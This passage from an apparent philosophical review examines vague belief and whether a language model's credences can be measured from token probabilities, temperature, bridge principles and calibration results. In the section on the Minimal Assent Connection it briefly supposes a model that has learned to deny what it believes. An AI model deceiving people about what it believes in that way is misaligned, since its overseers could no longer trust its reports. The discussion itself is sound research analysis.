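To apply it, we divide the possibilities into three: the creature definitely has beliefs, it definitely doesn't, or it is a borderline case. Ruth's confidence that it has beliefs should equal the probability of the first, and her confidence that it doesn't should equal the probability of the second. The two add up to 1 minus the probability that it is a borderline case. Both are 0.5 for the striped creature and 0 for the spotted one. Ruth should still be fully confident that the spotted creature either has beliefs or doesn't, because that is a truth of logic.

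It seems odd to be certain that one of two things is true but have no confidence in either. Field's explanation is that treating a question as having no definite answer partly means refusing to divide one's confidence between the answers. Ruth can wonder which species the striped creature belongs to. But if she learned all about the spotted creature and still wondered whether it was really a believer, she would be treating a borderline case as a question whose answer she hadn't yet found.

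Field's theory also handles the case of the brown relative well. Ruth has zero confidence that both animals have beliefs and zero confidence that only the brown one does. But she can be fully confident that the second claim is false while having zero confidence that the first is false.

A weakness is that she must have zero confidence in every claim she takes to be definitely borderline. She may be more inclined to call the spotted creature a believer than the brown one, but having zero confidence in both claims can't represent that difference. Wright also observes that we don't treat a hesitant "yes" or "no" about a borderline case as a mistake. A colleague who said "yes, on balance" about a stone would seem incompetent, but he wouldn't if he said it about the spotted creature. Field can reply that such a verdict expresses a choice about how to use the word rather than confidence in a fact.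 Whether this reply is right depends on whether the colleague thinks he is reporting something about the animal.

Ruth may also be unsure whether an animal is a borderline believer. Field allows for this, and thinks that things are often neither definitely clear cases nor definitely borderline ones. Many real observers are therefore in a more complicated situation than someone who is certain that an animal is a borderline believer.

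### Averaging degrees of truth

Nicholas J. J. Smith thinks that "the spotted creature has beliefs" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. On his theory, a person's degree of belief in a claim is the degree of truth she should expect it to have. To calculate it, we multiply the claim's degree of truth in each possible situation by how likely she thinks that situation is, and add the results.

For the striped creature, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the claim about the spotted creature is half true, Ruth's degree of belief in it is 1 × 0.5, which is also 0.5. So the formula gives the same number for being 50 percent confident that something is fully a believer and for being certain that it is halfway to being one.

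Smith wants a single number because he thinks of a degree of belief as the strength of a tendency to act as if something were true, and argues that nobody can have two such strengths at once. If a dog that might be dangerous barks, a person can't both back away slowly and run off screaming. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, replies that doing only one thing doesn't show that a single tendency produced it. People's tendencies may be too messy for one number to sum up.

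Keefe also objects that Smith's theory gives everyone who knows the facts the same degree of belief. Two biologists might know everything the spotted creature can do, but one might use "believer" a little more generously. We would naturally say that she has a higher degree of belief that the creature has beliefs. But neither biologist is uncertain about the creature, so Smith's formula gives both a degree of belief equal to the claim's actual degree of truth. To avoid this, the formula would have to use each biologist's own judgement of how true the claim is.

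Smith's rules for "and" and "not" are like Schiffer's, so the brown relative causes the same problem. They also imply that if it is half true that the spotted creature has beliefs, it is half true that it doesn't, and half true that it both does and doesn't. Ruth should then believe this contradiction to degree 0.5, which Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, finds implausible, as many people will. Williams mentions another way to understand half-truth, on which an ideal judge would be disposed to say "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. Such a judge would resemble Geraldine, whose opinion about her son changes with the company she is in, except that the judge's changing answers would not be a fault.

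### What the single number leaves out

Most real observers are probably in a mixture of Ruth's two states. Suppose a diner thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a lobster clearly has beliefs, a 0.2 chance that it clearly doesn't, and a 0.3 chance that it is exactly halfway between. The theories would describe the three animals as follows.

| Theory | Striped creature | Spotted creature | Lobster |
|---|---|---|---|
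| Epistemicism | 0.5 that it has beliefs | Perhaps 0.5 that it has beliefs | 0.65, if a halfway case is equally likely to fall on either side of the line |
| Schiffer | Standard belief of 0.5 each way | Vagueness-related belief of 0.5 each way | Standard: 0.5 for, 0.2 against. Vagueness-related: 0.15 each way |
| Field | 0.5 for, 0.5 against | 0 for, 0 against | 0.5 for, 0.2 against |
| Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

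We can tell from Schiffer's and Field's numbers how much of the diner's hesitation is due to vagueness. Smith's 0.65 could also describe someone who is certain that the lobster is a borderline case, slightly closer to being a believer than not. An epistemicist's 0.65 is no more informative by itself, although she can add whether the diner is unsure about the animal or about where the line falls.

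According to *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025), two rational people can have the same preferences and the same combined degree of belief but make different decisions. Ruth's aquarium shows how this might happen. Suppose a better tank costs $40, and she thinks it would do $100 worth of good for an animal with beliefs, none for one without, and $50 worth for one exactly halfway between. The expected good is $50 for either creature, so buying the tank gives an expected gain of $10.

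Now suppose she can first pay $15 for a genetic test. If she tests the striped creature, she will buy the tank only if it has beliefs. Half the time she will gain $60, and half the time she will buy nothing, so she will gain $30 on average, or $15 after paying for the test. That is better than $10, so she should order the test. Testing the spotted creature would waste $15, because she already knows what it is.

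Smith could fairly reply that Ruth's other degrees of belief explain the difference. She has a degree of belief of 0.5 that the striped creature belongs to the maze-learning species, and no similar doubt about the spotted one. She also has a degree of belief of 0 that the striped creature both has and lacks beliefs, compared with 0.5 for the spotted one. So Smith's theory still captures the difference in her overall state of mind. But a visitor who hears only "0.5" can't tell whether a test would be worth paying for.

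Bets raise a similar difficulty. Smith agrees that it is irrational to bet on a borderline claim in the ordinary way, since nobody could settle the bet. Ruth could sensibly pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the striped creature has beliefs, but she shouldn't buy a ticket on the spotted one at any price. Keefe concludes that a combined figure isn't much use unless we also know what went into it.

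The difference can affect choices even when there is nothing to test or bet on. Keefe adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington, in which someone wants coffee but does not want a drink halfway between coffee and tea. The same person might happily take a sealed flask that is equally likely to contain either. Smith could say that this person wants something that is definitely coffee. Keefe accepts that this may work for coffee, but thinks people have many other patterns of preference. Someone might be almost as happy with nearly clear cases as with clear ones, then quickly lose interest as the cases become less clear.

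Keefe doubts that there is one correct attitude to a borderline claim. A reasonable person might say of the spotted creature that she doesn't know whether it has beliefs, that it neither has nor lacks them, or that it is "believer-ish". Sometimes she will partly believe that it has beliefs, but not always to a fairly exact degree. Keefe's view fits how people talk better than any of the formulas, but it gives less guidance to someone who has to decide about a tank.

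### Could certainty draw a sharp line?

This would be simpler if "has beliefs" weren't vague. Some philosophers, including Roger Clarke and Dylan Dodd, identify belief with certainty, or a credence of 1. On their view, there might be a sharp line between believers and everything else, and Ruth's only doubt about the spotted creature would be whether it was ever certain of anything.

Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that requiring complete certainty for belief sets the standard far too high. She believes that Bern is in Switzerland, but she is less confident of this than she is that London is in England, and she can imagine evidence that would make her doubt either. By that standard, people would have almost no beliefs, and Ruth's maze-learning animals would probably not have any more.

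Clarke's solution is to measure a person's confidence only against the possibilities she takes seriously at the time. In ordinary conversation, people ignore the possibility of an elaborate conspiracy about Swiss geography, so they can have a credence of 1 that Bern is in Switzerland. That credence can fall below 1 when somebody raises the possibility.

Keefe replies that it is unclear which possibilities a person takes seriously. If we count only those she is consciously thinking about, there are too few to give her sensible credences about most things. If we also count those she has in mind less explicitly, they range gradually from ones she would mention at once to ones that would never occur to her, with no sharp point at which she starts to ignore them. Confidence can also vary while the possibilities stay the same, as when a pessimist dwells on an unlikely disaster that an optimist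 knows about but refuses to worry about.

The same problem arises for the spotted creature. As it swims to the corner where Ruth usually feeds it, it may glance at the others. Whether it is certain that the food is in the usual corner depends on whether it takes seriously the possibility that the food is elsewhere, and its behaviour may not show whether it does. If it is vague whether the creature is certain of anything, then on Clarke's view it is still vague whether the creature has any beliefs.

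Keefe recommends accepting that "believes" is vague, as "tall" and "red" are. So if Ruth watches the striped creature get through most of a maze and her credence that it has beliefs rises to 0.9, it may be unclear whether she believes that it has them. It was unclear in the same way whether Ana believed the shop was open once she saw the light on. But the creature is either fully a believer or not one at all.

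## Can a model's degrees of belief be read off its token probabilities?

Researchers can ask a language model how confident it is, which Ruth can't do with her sea creatures. They can often also look at the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token, but these may not be its degrees of belief.

### Three ways of measuring a model's confidence

Keeling and Street sort the usual methods into three groups. The simplest is to ask the model. If it answers "75%" to "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. Another method is to ask many times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 out of 100 are "David Fincher", the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95. The last method uses token probabilities directly. The researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability of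 the token "True". Keeling and Street quote Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who wrote that the probabilities of a model's top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure".

Because the software picks each token at random, weighted by probability, a model that outputs "75%" once might output "90%" the next time, so a single report can't be a direct reading of a fixed credence. Repeating the question and counting the answers avoids this problem. But when the answer is one token long, the frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of trials grows. All three methods therefore depend on what we can learn from token probabilities.

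Keeling and Street think that researchers who use these methods generally mean that a model has credences in the same sense as Ana. They consider two less literal readings. "The model is 75 percent confident" might be shorthand for a claim about which token is likely to come next, but researchers also attribute confidence in propositions about film directors, not just about text. Or it might just mean that the model can supply a useful number. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know how far to trust a chatbot's answers, but many of these researchers say they want honest models, which report their own internal states accurately. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned that a model could produce well-matched probabilities merely by imitating a person who does, which assumes that imitating confidence differs from having it.

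Some people use the word "belief" more loosely. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts a talk whose speaker wants to infer a model's utility function from its "reported beliefs" and its decisions in medical cases. A listener objects that it isn't clear that language models have beliefs like people do. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. The speaker needs a probability to put into a calculation, much as Savage did, while the listener is thinking of a state of mind. Keeling and Street's reading fits this speaker less well than it fits researchers who are trying to make models honest.

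If researchers do mean their claims literally, and models have no credences, then all three methods fail because there is nothing for them to measure. No model would be 75 percent confident of anything, though its token probabilities might still help to predict which of its answers are wrong.

### Are there any credences to measure?

Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence was inconclusive. They considered whether credences might best explain what models can do. For example, a model could move around a simulated environment using text commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout. It may have done this using internal states that corresponded to degrees of confidence about where things were, or by picking up statistical patterns in language.

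They found more support in experiments with probes, small networks trained to detect information in a larger network's internal activity. Probes could predict better than chance whether a statement was true from the activity it produced in a language model. This suggests that the model has information about truth, but Keeling and Street pointed out that the state carrying this information might not be a belief. If a model had stronger desires for true propositions, a probe could use those just as well. Even a belief-like state might only sort statements into true and false, without assigning degrees of confidence.

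Several later papers are more favourable to the idea that models have beliefs. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) argue that people's everyday habit of attributing beliefs to models is some reason to accept that models have them, though other evidence could outweigh it. They think attributing conscious experience is more demanding and calls for more caution. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet important requirements of several philosophical theories of representation.

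Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria that an internal state should meet to count as a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against these criteria. They found only moderate coherence, but altering a model's internal activity along the directions their probes had found reliably changed its behaviour, so the model does seem to use the information the probes detect.

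This is a stronger case for belief-like states than Keeling and Street had. But these states are inside the network, and finding them doesn't show whether the probability of the token "True" measures them well.

### From tokens to propositions

If someone enters "Some people say the Earth is", a good language model will give a high probability to "flat", because that is how such sentences tend to continue. That probability is not the model's confidence that the Earth is flat. The same model may give nearly all the probability to "No" after the question "Is the Earth flat?"

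Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that a model's token probabilities often can't be read as its degrees of belief, even when it is answering a direct question. Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that has learned how people write might give "heads" a probability of 0.8 because that word is more common in texts about coin tosses. A model whose developers reward it for correct predictions should instead always output "heads". If it outputs "heads" with probability q, it will be right with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. It would then be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if it matched the coin by setting q to 0.6.

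A model can therefore have excellent information that the chance of heads is 0.6 and still assign a token probability of 0.8 or 1. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer, although they acknowledge that these stated probabilities are often inaccurate. They also think that researchers who call models "overconfident" on the basis of token probabilities often make a category error by confusing the probability that a model will give an answer with the probability that the answer is correct.

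This criticism is fair when developers reward only the best guess, but not all training works that way. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text, and developers usually penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model learned from faithful reports of the coin's tosses, its average penalty would be −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.6. Developers often use the same penalty when they later train a model on good answers to questions. Whether the probability of an answer could reflect the chance that it is correct therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model.

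A token's probability also depends on what people wrote in the training texts. Wagner and Abend mention evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The texts may also reflect mistaken opinions. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a model that matched the distribution of opinions would confidently assert this in about one conversation in ten, and its probability of 0.1 would measure how common the opinion is.

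*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports a case in which a prompt's wording seems to have influenced a language model too much. The prompt gave five pieces of evidence about which of several states was actual. The language model put almost all its probability on one state, B, whereas a statistical model that combined all the evidence with background probabilities favoured another, A. Two phrases in the prompt, about normal funding and elevated volatility, were literal cues for B. This is a good reason not to use the raw token probabilities to estimate the state, but it doesn't show that they fail to measure the language model's confidence, because the model might have been confident in B and wrong.

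### Turning the temperature up and down

Token probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature. A language model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The software then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / (e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T) + … + e^(x_N/T))

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

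As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, changing the temperature from 1 to T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives 0.80 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "No", a ratio of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 we square the ratio to get 16 to 1, so the probability of "Yes" rises to 16/17, or about 0.94. At temperature 2 we take the square root of the original ratio to get 2 to 1, so the probability of "Yes" falls to about 0.67.

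The question, the logits and the model's training are the same in all three cases. If the model's credence were the probability of "Yes" at whatever temperature the user chose, the user could make the model more confident that Fincher directed the film by changing the temperature, without giving it any evidence.

Keeling and Street plausibly reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is privileged, even though other temperatures can be chosen. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities at that temperature fit the training text, and other temperatures distort what it has learned.

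Counting answers requires a similar precaution. In top-p sampling, the software chooses only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the set contains only "Yes". A hundred trials will then all produce "Yes", and a researcher who counts the answers will record a credence of 1. Keeling and Street suggest setting the threshold to 1, so that the software samples every token according to its probability.

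These precautions let us identify the probabilities the model learned in training. Keeling and Street add that we would still need a positive reason to think those probabilities indicate its credences.

### Adding up the answers

A rule for getting a credence in a proposition from token probabilities is called a bridge principle. Suppose someone enters "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model computes these probabilities for the next token at temperature 1:

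| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "yes" | 0.15 |
| "Correct" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| Any other token | 0.08 |

According to what Keeling and Street call the additive bridge principle, a model's credence in a proposition is the total probability of all the tokens that affirm it. "Yes", "yes" and "Correct" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, so the model's credence in that proposition would be 0.55 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.80. Counting only "Yes" would give 0.55, but there is no reason to ignore the other two tokens.

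Keeling and Street reject this principle because some of the probability goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny the proposition, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke". If we add up the denials in the same way, the credence that Fincher didn't direct the film is 0.12, and the credences for and against add up to only 0.92. The missing 0.08 needn't represent doubt about whether Fincher directed it. The problem is worse with evasive models. If half of the probability went to replies beginning "As an AI language model", the additive principle could never give a credence above 0.5, however confident the model was.

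We can try to fix this by considering only affirmations and denials and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The credence is then 0.80/0.92, or about 0.87. Researchers often use only two tokens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks a model whether an animal fits a series of earlier questions and answers, and rescales the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the same way. For the distribution in the table, that would give 0.55/0.67, or about 0.82. The same output can therefore yield a credence of 0.55, 0.80, 0.82 or 0.87, depending on the rule.

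For models that reason before they answer, these researchers use probabilities stated in the reply instead of token probabilities. When a reply isn't in the right format, they record 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". This happens less than once in a thousand replies, so it doesn't affect their results. But a 0.5 recorded for this reason is a placeholder, not a credence, just as it would be if someone wrote down 0.5 for Ana because she had never thought about the shop owner's middle name.

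For longer answers, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes a method with two stages. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole phrase, and a separate rule matches phrases to the states of the world they describe. The second stage is essential because the probability of any one phrase can be tiny. A fifty-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.8 has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. That may only mean that there are many ways to say that Fincher directed the film.

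### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge principle based on what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They consider how a model would respond to the question "Is it the case that p?" The assent probability, as(p), is the total probability of all the replies that simply agree, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more". The dissent probability, ds(p), is the total for replies that simply disagree. The model's credence in p is then:

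cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the probabilities in the table were for responses to this question, the credence would again be 0.87. The formula has the same form as a "normalised" principle that Keeling and Street considered and rejected. They agree that it is reasonable to ignore "triangle", but "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" all express attitudes to the question. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.02 to replies that assent, 0.01 to replies that dissent and 0.97 to "I'm not sure". The formula gives it a credence of 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67. If the 0.97 went to "almost certainly" instead, the credence would still be 0.67, because the formula ignores that 0.97.

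Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies because they want to check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, and they couldn't do this if those expressions helped to determine the credence. They suggest treating "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first part. But a reply of "probably" doesn't contain a plain "yes" to count separately.

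Including hedges would be difficult too. Keeling and Street ask how to combine a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". The word "probably" itself expresses a degree of confidence, while the 0.12 is the probability that the model outputs that word. We could score "yes" as 1, "probably" as perhaps 0.75 and "no" as 0, and take a weighted average. But this treats "yes" as expressing certainty, and if it does, a model that is 70 percent confident shouldn't output "yes" at all.

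Keeling and Street raise the further difficulty that a model's probabilities can change with the wording of a question, even when the proposition is the same, as when we ask whether Fincher was the film's director instead of whether he directed it. Hofweber and colleagues choose one wording, but it has no special authority. If a model scored 0.87 with one wording and 0.85 with another, we could reasonably take the average, since people's answers also vary a little with wording. But if the scores were 0.95 and 0.05, the average would be as misleading as saying that Geraldine is 40 percent confident that her son smokes.

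The formula also assumes that the model isn't lying. Hofweber and colleagues say the formula applies only to "revealed belief", meaning belief that shows up in a model's answers. If a model had learned to deny things it believed, the formula would assign it a low credence in propositions it was very confident were true.

The same set of probabilities can also arise for different reasons. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train several variants of the same model. If five variants each strongly prefer a different answer, their average may be the same as if all five had spread their probability evenly. Their system therefore records the lowest and highest probability that any variant gives to each answer. It commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is higher than the highest probability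 of every other answer. On multiple-choice tests, it committed on 73 to 91 percent of questions and was right on 89 to 98 percent of those. The probability ranges resemble the families of credence functions that Joyce uses for people with incomplete evidence. They are useful for deciding when to trust an answer, but we would still need a bridge principle to treat them as a model's credences.

### Does the formula show that a model believes anything?

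Hofweber and colleagues discuss whether models have beliefs before turning to their formula, which they don't use to show that models do. They begin by rejecting a quick argument that language models must have beliefs because they know things, such as the capital of France. We can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. Similarly, we might learn from a model that merely carries information.

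They are willing to assume that a model's internal states represent the world, but they point out that not all representations are beliefs. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, but believing it would be a mistake. They conclude that a belief is a state that is defective if false. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained don't meet this condition, because their purpose is to predict text. If an inaccurate but simple picture of the world helped the model predict text better, that picture wouldn't be defective.

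Further training can change this. If human raters reward a model for truthful answers, truth may become part of the purpose of its internal states, which can then be beliefs. Connecting a camera to the model, or training it on texts that developers chose because they were true, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they think is true, and do not specify exactly what is required.

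The formula then measures the strength of the beliefs, "assuming we can talk about belief in the model at all". But Hofweber and colleagues also say that it applies to every language model, and they discuss the credences of models that have had only pretraining, though on their own account these models have no beliefs. They note that such a model could have a credence above 0.5 both in a proposition and in its negation, because it learned from inconsistent texts. The formula would also give a credence of 0.87 to a spinner with "yes" on 87 percent of its face and "no" on the rest, so a score of 0.87 is not evidence of belief.

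Wagner and Abend's coin raises another problem for this account. Rewarding a model for truthful answers is supposed to help give it beliefs, but it can also push the probability of the model's best answer towards 1, even when that answer has only a 60 percent chance of being right. Token probabilities may therefore measure a model's confidence less accurately when the model has a better claim to have beliefs. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising a model for moving too far from the probabilities it learned in pretraining, so its importance varies between models.

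Hofweber and colleagues also conflate credence with resistance to evidence. They write that a belief is "harder to give... up" when its credence is closer to 1. But Bea and Carl showed that two people can have the same credence in heads even though one is much easier to persuade. Two models could likewise both score 0.87 on the question about Fincher. If the user then added that a friend remembered seeing another director's name in the credits, one model's score might fall to 0.40 while the other's stayed at 0.86. The formula uses only the probabilities before the new evidence, so it doesn't measure this difference. It would work just as well without the remark about giving beliefs up.

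### "It has only probabilities, so it has no beliefs"

People sometimes argue that language models can't believe anything because they only compute the probability of the next word. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that models "lack the sorts of attitudes needed to determine the meanings of their outputs". They base this partly on how models are trained and process information. A hasty reader might take this to mean that computing token probabilities rules out having beliefs.

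Even if a model only computes token probabilities, it doesn't follow that it has no beliefs. Someone could equally say that Ana's brain only has cells that send signals to one another, but those signals may be how she comes to have beliefs. The argument also needs the premise that a system that computes token probabilities has no other states that could be beliefs about the world. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call people who reason this way "Just an X" sceptics.

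Hattiangadi and Schoubye supply a version of the missing premise, which is that a system's training task limits what its internal states can be about. They argue that when Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. They think a language model has no such intention, partly because it has only ever learned to predict tokens, so nothing settles what its output means.

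A critic could reply that a task doesn't determine how a system comes to perform it. For example, natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and it produced humans, who have beliefs about film directors. Hofweber and colleagues' premise that beliefs must aim at truth supports a stronger argument, but only about models with no training beyond pretraining. Someone who accepts Dennett's account of belief would reject both premises, because on that account whether a system has beliefs depends on how well attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts what it does.

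### "Its probabilities are graded, so it is partly a believer"

The opposite mistake is to infer that a model is partly a believer because its probabilities come in degrees. People seldom say this outright, but some descriptions could encourage it. Freedman and Toni (2026) report in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* that models "behave as if guided by probabilistic local priorities over attributes", and call this evidence of "superficial belief". A reader might suppose the beliefs are superficial because the priorities are probabilistic.

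A more charitable reading is that "superficial" refers to another of their findings, that models have only a limited ability to say which attributes drive their decisions. People can have the same limitation and still be fully believers. A woman choosing a flat might say that she cares most about the rent, while her choices show that she cares more about the length of her commute.

Graded probabilities don't make something a partial believer. Ana has graded credences and is a complete believer. A simple program that suggests the next word of a text message also computes graded probabilities, but this is no reason to think it has even a small part of what belief requires. As a model's temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1 and the others approach 0. If graded probabilities made a model only partly a believer, the user could change how much of a believer it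 was by adjusting the temperature.

The missing premise is that the degree to which something is a believer depends on how its probabilities are spread. None of the accounts of belief discussed so far supports that. Bryan Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, does put agents on a scale, which runs from those that we can't really describe as having beliefs to an agent that always updates its credences perfectly and maximises expected utility. But an agent's place on this scale depends on whether we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and similar states to it. An agent at the top could have a credence of 0.5 on almost every question anyone asked it.

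## Does good calibration show that a model has beliefs?

A weather forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the things she forecasts happen. For example, if she gives rain a 70 percent chance on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Researchers can test language models in the same way, by comparing a model's confidence in each answer, however they extract it, with whether the answer was right. Some researchers treat good calibration as a sign that the model believes things.

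### A card that forecasts rain

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in a certain town, and a card on the post office door always reads "30 percent". The card has no beliefs, but as a daily forecast of rain it is perfectly calibrated. Petra, who lives in the town, looks at the sky every morning, predicts "rain" or "dry", and says she is 90 percent sure. She is right on 70 percent of days, so she is badly calibrated, but she is plainly a believer, with opinions about clouds and seasons.

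The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. We sort the forecasts into groups with similar confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that came true. Then we average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

Here N is the total number of forecasts, n₁ is the number in the first group, a₁ is the share of that group that came true and c₁ is the group's average confidence. The card has only one group, so its ECE is |0.3 − 0.3| = 0. Petra's ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2.

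The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The card scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 on wet days and 0.3² = 0.09 on dry ones, so its average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Petra scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, so the card does better than she does on both measures.

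The card is an uninformative forecaster because its forecast is the same every day. Suppose somebody replaces it with a screen wired to a barometer. On the 40 percent of days when the pressure is low, the screen shows "60 percent", and it rains on 60 percent of them. On the other days it shows "10 percent", and it rains on 10 percent of them. The screen's ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is 0.15. It also does better than the card on a third measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, counting ties as half. The screen's AUROC is about 0.79, compared with 0.5 for the card, but the screen doesn't believe anything either.

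Calibration also depends on which cases we count. If we carried the card to a town where it rains on 60 percent of days, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.3, although the card itself would be unchanged.

### Language models that "mostly know what they know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether Anthropic's language models could identify which of their answers were right. They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities that the largest model assigned to the letters matched well with how often those options were correct, and smaller models were less well calibrated. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

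The models were then shown their own answers to open questions and asked whether each was true or false. The answers that a model gave a probability above 0.5 of being true were correct much more often than its answers overall.

In another experiment, they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Models trained only on trivia also made useful predictions about arithmetic and computer code, but those predictions were often badly calibrated. The largest model predicted an 18 percent chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the question followed a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame, the prediction rose to 78 percent, although nobody had trained the model to take such articles into account.

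These predictions might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same design but trained on different texts. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average prediction was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. So each model's predictions contained some information about that model in particular, but the differences were small, and general difficulty may explain most of what the predictions captured.

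In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They trained it on addition and subtraction, using its actual success rate on each kind of problem as the correct confidence, and then tested it on other problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, GPT-3's calibration error was 16.4 percentage points, compared with 31.1 for a baseline that gave the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, the baseline was better calibrated, with an error of 8.5 points compared with GPT-3's 19.0.

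Lin and colleagues raised the worry that a model might only be imitating a calibrated person, but they thought this was unlikely if the model stayed calibrated across diverse questions. Sums are a good test because GPT-3's median success rate on the training problems was only 21 percent. If it had copied the confidence of someone good at arithmetic, it would have been very overconfident. Imitation is a more serious worry for questions about the outside world. A model that repeats a good forecaster's "70 percent" will be as well calibrated about rain as she is, even if it has no other information about the weather.

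### Why predicting text produces calibration

The usual penalty in pretraining is lowest, on average, when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, as it was for the biased coin. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a large set of questions, and that answer is right 60 percent of the time. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the average penalty. Training makes a vast number of small adjustments to reduce the penalty, so we should expect it to make this one.

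In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem about whole answers. They measure confidence by grouping answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and taking the total probability of the most likely group. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when adjusting that group's probability, based only on its current value, cannot reduce the average penalty. It is plausible that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments, but this is an assumption.

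A model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities for its first token, before any answer has appeared. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would be calibrated only when it could easily predict the spread of its own answers in advance.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They sampled 50 answers to each question and counted how many had the same meaning. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly. When these models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100 percent of the 50 samples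 because different chains of reasoning reached different answers.

Pretraining can explain calibration without mentioning beliefs, but this doesn't rule them out, just as explaining human abilities by natural selection doesn't rule out human beliefs. Pretraining could have made a model calibrated by giving it credences about capital cities, or by giving it accurate expectations about which words follow a question. For most trivia, both would produce similar probabilities, because the training texts mostly contain the right answers.

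Questions that people often get wrong might help separate them. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. However, Kadavath and colleagues found large models well calibrated on the same test when it offered lettered options, so the format of the question matters as well as its subject.

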